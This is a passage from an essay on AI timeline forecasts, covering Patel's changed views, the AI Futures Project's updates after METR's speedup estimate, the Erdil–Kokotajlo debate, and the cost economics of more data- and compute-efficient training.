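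Someone still has to choose what to measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel answers Cindy Wu, a commenter on X, who objects that defining a measure models can't exploit is most of the work of building AGI. He suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Text prediction has remained a good guide to progress. Games look less promising, because ARC-AGI-3 was a careful attempt to measure this, and models mastered it within nine months without learning to do Epoch's work.

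### How forecasters weigh the evidence

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that the AI Futures Project's forecasts had hardly changed. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group uses this term for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI.

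Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they give as the main reason METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. Measured in logarithms, that share is a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7-fold, which put the real world five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario.

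That is a large change to base on one estimate from one company. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration in each case, it would multiply the pace by between 1.2 and 2.4. At the low end, AI would shorten the schedule only slightly. METR also published quickly and warned that its model might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the conclusion.

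Patel changed his mind in the same month, and his case is more instructive because he had been a leading defender of the human advantage. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he was puzzled that people who expected AGI soon were also enthusiastic about training models in one skill after another, since that training would be pointless if models could learn like people. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI might match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months.

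Patel still thinks people learn much better than models do. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, and that AI is worse than people at almost everything. But he has changed his mind about how much this matters for research. He now expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems that learn as generally as people do. On this view, the large gap in learning would delay those systems only slightly.

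Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, he put the chance of AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 at no more than about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI could keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data through many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo expects limits such as data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI has taken over the research.

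Erdil's forecast still allows for rapid improvement in some areas where people have looked strongest. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo also agree that even a 20 percent chance is high enough to require a plan.

The evidence so far fits a position between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's. AI is speeding up well-defined research, which Erdil may underrate in his median, but the one direct test of inventing a training method gives little support for a superhuman researcher in 2027. If current models scored better on a repeat of that test with a new method, that would be a good reason to move toward Kokotajlo's position.

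### Where efficiency would still matter

Spreading the cost of training over many users does not help with work that few people do. Suppose 300 experts each spend 100 hours teaching a model one skill, at $100 an hour, for a total of $3 million. If a person could learn the same skill in a 40-hour week at $50 an hour, or $2,000, teaching the model would pay off only if it saved training about 1,500 people. Far more people than that need to learn programming, but far fewer need to learn to maintain one factory's unusual machines. If the model needed only a hundredth of the teaching, it would pay off after 15 people.

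Current models also do worst on specialist work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a benchmark from tasks in fields such as chip design, materials science and finance, and the best model scored 12 percent when *GDPx* (2026) introduced it. The firm chose difficult tasks in valuable fields, so the score is weak evidence of how models would do in ordinary jobs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks are worth too little to justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

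The same problem is worse when a model has to adapt on the job. What it learns about one office's clients and habits is useful mainly to that office, so the effort of teaching it isn't shared with anyone else. Learning efficiently from a few corrections would matter most here, because a company cannot teach a model these details by collecting more of other people's work. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, require people to deal every day with problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now, largely because AI makes them more productive.

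More efficient training would also speed up research. With 100,000 chips, a company can do three or four runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. If each run took a thousandth of the computation, it could do about ten a day. Researchers could test ideas at full size instead of relying on small experiments, which can mislead them because some of the most valuable inventions help only at scale. This benefit requires better compute efficiency, because if a method saved data by using 200 times as much computation, as *q0* did, the company could run fewer experiments.

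If training took a thousandth of the computation, renting the chips for a run like Grok 4's would cost about $490,000 instead of $490 million. Thousands of universities and small companies could then afford to train a model that only a few companies can afford today.
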